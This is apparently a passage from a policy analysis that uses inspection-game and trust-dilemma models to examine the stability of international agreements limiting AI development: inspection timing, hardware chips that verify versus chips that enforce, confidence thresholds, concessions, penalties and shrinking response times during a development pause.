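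Inspection games, a branch of game theory with roots in arms control, can estimate the first part of the delay. *Inspection Games over Time* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2020) considers a store of used nuclear fuel that inspectors check fully at the end of each year and can also visit on up to three quarterly dates. The operator times a violation to stay undetected for as long as possible, and the inspectors choose their dates to keep that time short. The table gives the expected delay, assuming every visit detects any violation already under way, and converts it to P(W|D) at five points a month.

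| Visits before the final check | Expected delay | First defector's chance of winning | Stable at U(W) = 1.5? | Stable at U(W) = 2? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.5 months | 0.78 | No | No |
| 2 | 4 months | 0.70 | Yes | No |
| 3 | 3 months | 0.65 | Yes | No |

With one visit, the expected delay is longer than the 145-day training run used earlier, however thorough the inspectors are. Two visits leave the rival less than a month for everything else it has to do.

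Inspectors also have to be unpredictable. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) analyses an inspector with a limited number of visits to spread over a longer series of periods, while the other side can count the visits already used. If being caught ends the violation but carries no further penalty, the inspector should make every combination of dates equally likely. With four visits in twelve months, the chance of a visit in the first month is then one in three.

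The inspector does better by announcing the odds of a visit in advance and letting a verifiable random device pick the dates, a strategy that *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) calls leadership. In von Stengel's model, the other side then complies while any visits remain and cheats once they are gone. If chip inspectors used their fourth and last visit of the year in July, a state could complete a 145-day training run before January. An agreement should therefore grant new visits before the old ones run out.

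*Timely inspection and deterrence* (2001) presents an inspection game with a deadline much like the nuclear timeliness goal. Let G be what the state gains if it escapes timely detection and L what it loses if caught in time. Alexander George's inequality, given earlier, implies that cheating leaves the state worse off on average if the probability of timely detection exceeds G/(G + L). The target probability therefore depends only on the ratio of gain to loss, as Avenhaus and Krieger point out for a related class of games. If the two are equal, the target is 50 percent, and if the gain is nine times the loss, it is 90 percent.

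False alarms raise the target because they make honesty less rewarding. If an honest state is falsely accused with probability α and loses f when that happens, the target becomes (G + αf)/(G + L). If G equals L, f is half of L, and α is the 45 percent calculated earlier for a sample of 59 chips, the target rises from 50 to about 61 percent.

### Chips that report and chips that enforce

Aarne and Petrie compare verification-only agreements with enforcing ones. In a verification-only agreement, governed chips produce proof of what they have computed but do not prevent violations. In an enforcing agreement, the chips block forbidden computations, and no member can change the rules alone.

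A member cannot abandon an agreement overnight if its own chips enforce the rules, because the chips would keep restricting what it can do. An agreement that relies only on verification can collapse much faster, because every member still has a large stock of unrestricted computing power that it can immediately redirect to whatever the agreement had forbidden. Aarne and Petrie call this a compute overhang and warn that it could lead to an extremely rapid and dangerous race.

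But the same freedom lets the victim of cheating respond as soon as it learns of the violation, which keeps P(W|D) fairly close to 0.5. Under an enforcing agreement, a victim of the hidden flaw described earlier can't respond as quickly, because it may need months to free its own chips. Suppose U(W) is 1.5, P(doom) is 10 percent, and the state with the hidden break has a 90 percent chance of winning. Defecting is then worth about 1.2, so the agreement fails. If a verification-only agreement held P(W|D) to 0.55, defecting would be worth only 0.74.

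For this reason, Aarne and Petrie expect verification-only agreements to be more stable, provided that obeying their rules removes the danger. This advantage shrinks if a class break also lets the cheater forge attestations. The rival would then learn of the cheating late, from an informer or a satellite picture, but could still respond immediately. A class break is therefore dangerous to both kinds of agreement, but more so to the kind that relies on the chips to enforce the rules.

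They describe one case in which enforcement would be more stable than verification. If a state could win a decisive advantage by breaking the rules for a few hours, even near-instant verification would come too late. They do not think this is particularly plausible at present. An agreement could also combine the two methods, with chips that block the most dangerous kinds of training and report on the rest.

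A more stable agreement is not always safer. In the model, the overhang makes an agreement more stable by making its collapse more dangerous, so states have more to fear from leaving. But the agreement could still collapse, for example after a false alarm, and the greater danger would then be real. If an agreement has a 5 percent chance of collapse and the race that follows has a 20 percent chance of catastrophe, the total risk is 1 percent. With an 8 percent chance of collapse but only a 10 percent chance of catastrophe afterward, the total risk falls to 0.8 percent.

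### How sure each side has to be of the other

The stability condition assumes that a state is certain its rival is complying. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2025) consider states that are uncertain. They argue that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers mutual restraint and races only if it expects the other to. In their illustration, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each state and a mutual race is worth 1. A state that races alone gets 2, and one that holds back alone gets nothing. With these numbers, a state should hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will do the same is greater than one in nine. This supports their view that even far-from-perfect verification could be enough.

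Aarne and Petrie's numbers are much less forgiving. Let R be U(W) × (1 − P(doom)), and suppose that two states that defect at the same time have equal chances of winning. Keeping the agreement is then the better choice only if the chance that the rival keeps it exceeds

R × (P(W|D) − 0.5) / (1 − R/2)

| First defector's chance of winning | Confidence needed in the rival |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | Any above zero |
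| 0.60 | 42% |
| 0.70 | 83% |
| 0.74 | Almost 100% |

The table uses a U(W) of 1.5 and a P(doom) of 10 percent. When P(W|D) is at its limit of 0.74, a state would have to be almost certain that its rival will comply. A workable agreement needs to keep P(W|D) well below that limit, and its inspections have to reassure honest states as well as catch dishonest ones.

Katzke and Futerman also show how mistrust can make a state accept a danger it recognises. Suppose the United States sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one, and a 20 percent chance that China will build one if the United States doesn't. If it considers both outcomes equally bad and cares only about national survival, it would build. Verification would reverse that choice if it cut the chance of China building one below 10 percent.

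The two sides may also disagree about the risk of catastrophe. Suppose U(W) is 2 for both and P(W|D) is 0.6. A state that puts P(doom) at 30 percent values defection at 0.84 and would rather keep the agreement. If its rival puts P(doom) at 5 percent, the rival values defection at 1.14 and would rather race. Once the cautious state understands this, it expects its rival to defect. It values waiting for that at 0.56 and defecting first at 0.84, so it has reason to break an agreement it would have preferred to keep. The member least worried about catastrophe therefore determines whether the agreement lasts, and shared evidence about the dangers could help stabilise it.

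### Losing without being destroyed

Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that a state would probably rather be conquered by humans than destroyed by AI. If losing is worth 0.5 instead of zero, the limit on P(W|D) in their main example falls from 0.74 to 0.61, and the highest U(W) that instant detection can offset falls from 2.2 to about 1.7. If losing is worth zero but catastrophe is worse than that, the limit on P(W|D) rises, reaching 0.81 when catastrophe is worth −1.

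The model also treats outcomes as all or nothing, which matters fairly little because a state can average partial victories and lesser disasters into its expected values. The assumption that actions are all or nothing matters more. If P(doom) were 40 percent and U(W) were 1.5, a state would not defect even if it were sure of winning, because defection would be worth only 0.9. But a state with such a lead could slow down and take more care. If that halved the risk to 20 percent, defection would be worth 1.2.

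Violations vary in size, and a minor one need not end the agreement. Aarne and Petrie suggest that an offender could accept more intrusive inspections for a time to rebuild trust. But they note that discovering one secret data centre would make other parties wonder how many more there were.

### Concessions and penalties

States rarely start from equal positions. Suppose the leader would have an 80 percent chance of winning a race, with U(W) at 1.5 and P(doom) at 10 percent. The race is then worth 1.08 to the leader and 0.27 to its rival. The leader would refuse an equal agreement, which is worth only 1 to each side. Aarne and Petrie propose that the weaker side offer concessions. A concession worth slightly more than 8 percent of the agreement's value to the leader would be enough, and the rival would still be far better off than in a race.

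Concessions can secure an agreement only if the two states together expect more from it than from racing. The race is worth R to them together and the agreement is worth 2, so if they can transfer value without losing any, a bargain exists only when R is below 2. At a P(doom) of 10 percent, that again requires a U(W) below about 2.2. Above that level, no division of the agreement's benefits will satisfy both governments.

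Penalties could keep an agreement stable beyond that limit. The model includes no punishment except the race itself, so an expected penalty can be subtracted from the value of defecting. With a U(W) of 3, a P(doom) of 10 percent and instant detection, defection is worth 1.35 times as much to the state as the agreement, so the penalty would have to exceed 35 percent of the agreement's value. As with the penalties on a single attacker, a winner might refuse to accept the punishment. If other governments could punish only a defector that lost the race, which would happen 45 percent of the time, the penalty would have to be about 78 percent of the agreement's value.

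### Why the time to respond shrinks

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a pause in frontier development that lasts 36 months. The game drops several of the assumptions above. The loser keeps some value, monitoring costs money, and a state that discovers cheating restarts its own programme only if that is in its interest. In Gan's example, mutual restraint is worth 2.5 to each side, an unanswered breakout 3.2 and a race 1.0. A secret advance doesn't pay if the chance of timely detection is at least

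(3.2 − 2.5) / (3.2 − 1.0)

or about 32 percent. This is enough to deter a state that reasons as the model assumes, but one that tried anyway would succeed 68 percent of the time.

The agreement gets harder to sustain because computing power keeps growing during the pause. A follower that starts cheating on the first day needs 12 months to catch up with the paused leader. If it waits a year before cheating, it needs 8.6 months, and after two years only 5.7. This leaves the leader less time to respond, so detection has to become faster and more expensive. With Gan's assumed costs, the two sides stop finding the agreement worthwhile after 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to 31.8 months, while doubling it prevents the agreement from starting.

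A slow response also shortens the agreement. If the leader needs one month to restart its programme, the agreement lasts 14.8 months, and if it needs two months, the agreement lasts 10.9. Faster growth in computing power shortens it too. If computing power doubles every three months instead of six, the agreement again lasts only 10.9 months. A chip agreement could slow this growth directly by limiting how many new chips its members install.

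A follower catches up even sooner when rivals are closely matched. One with as much computing power as the leader, but six months behind in capability, would catch up in 4.4 months. Deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example. This would make an agreement between the United States and China harder to keep stable if they are only months apart.

Gan chose the payoffs and monitoring costs for illustration, so the direction in which the dates move is more informative than the dates themselves. The example also assumes that a temporary lead is valuable in itself. If the only thing that mattered were reaching the most advanced AI first, the follower's breakout would not be decisive, because the leader would restart and still get there first.

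The monitoring cost covers only resources. Katzke and Futerman also point to a security risk, which the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman identified as the main obstacle to arms control. Inspections open enough to prove compliance may also reveal secrets and so weaken a state's defences. Katzke and Futerman suggest keeping large training clusters away from the computers that run military AI, so that inspectors can examine the clusters without seeing the military computers.

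A more dangerous race can also make an agreement less stable in Gan's model. In Aarne and Petrie's analysis, the victim of cheating always joins the race because losing is worth nothing to it. In Gan's model, the victim may prefer to lose. When Gan raises the chance of catastrophe in a race to 80 percent, the leader would rather stay paused than respond to cheating, so no amount of monitoring can deter the other side. The leader's threat to race becomes believable only after about six months of safety research have lowered that risk. At the baseline monitoring cost, the agreement is workable from month 6.1 to month 10.4.
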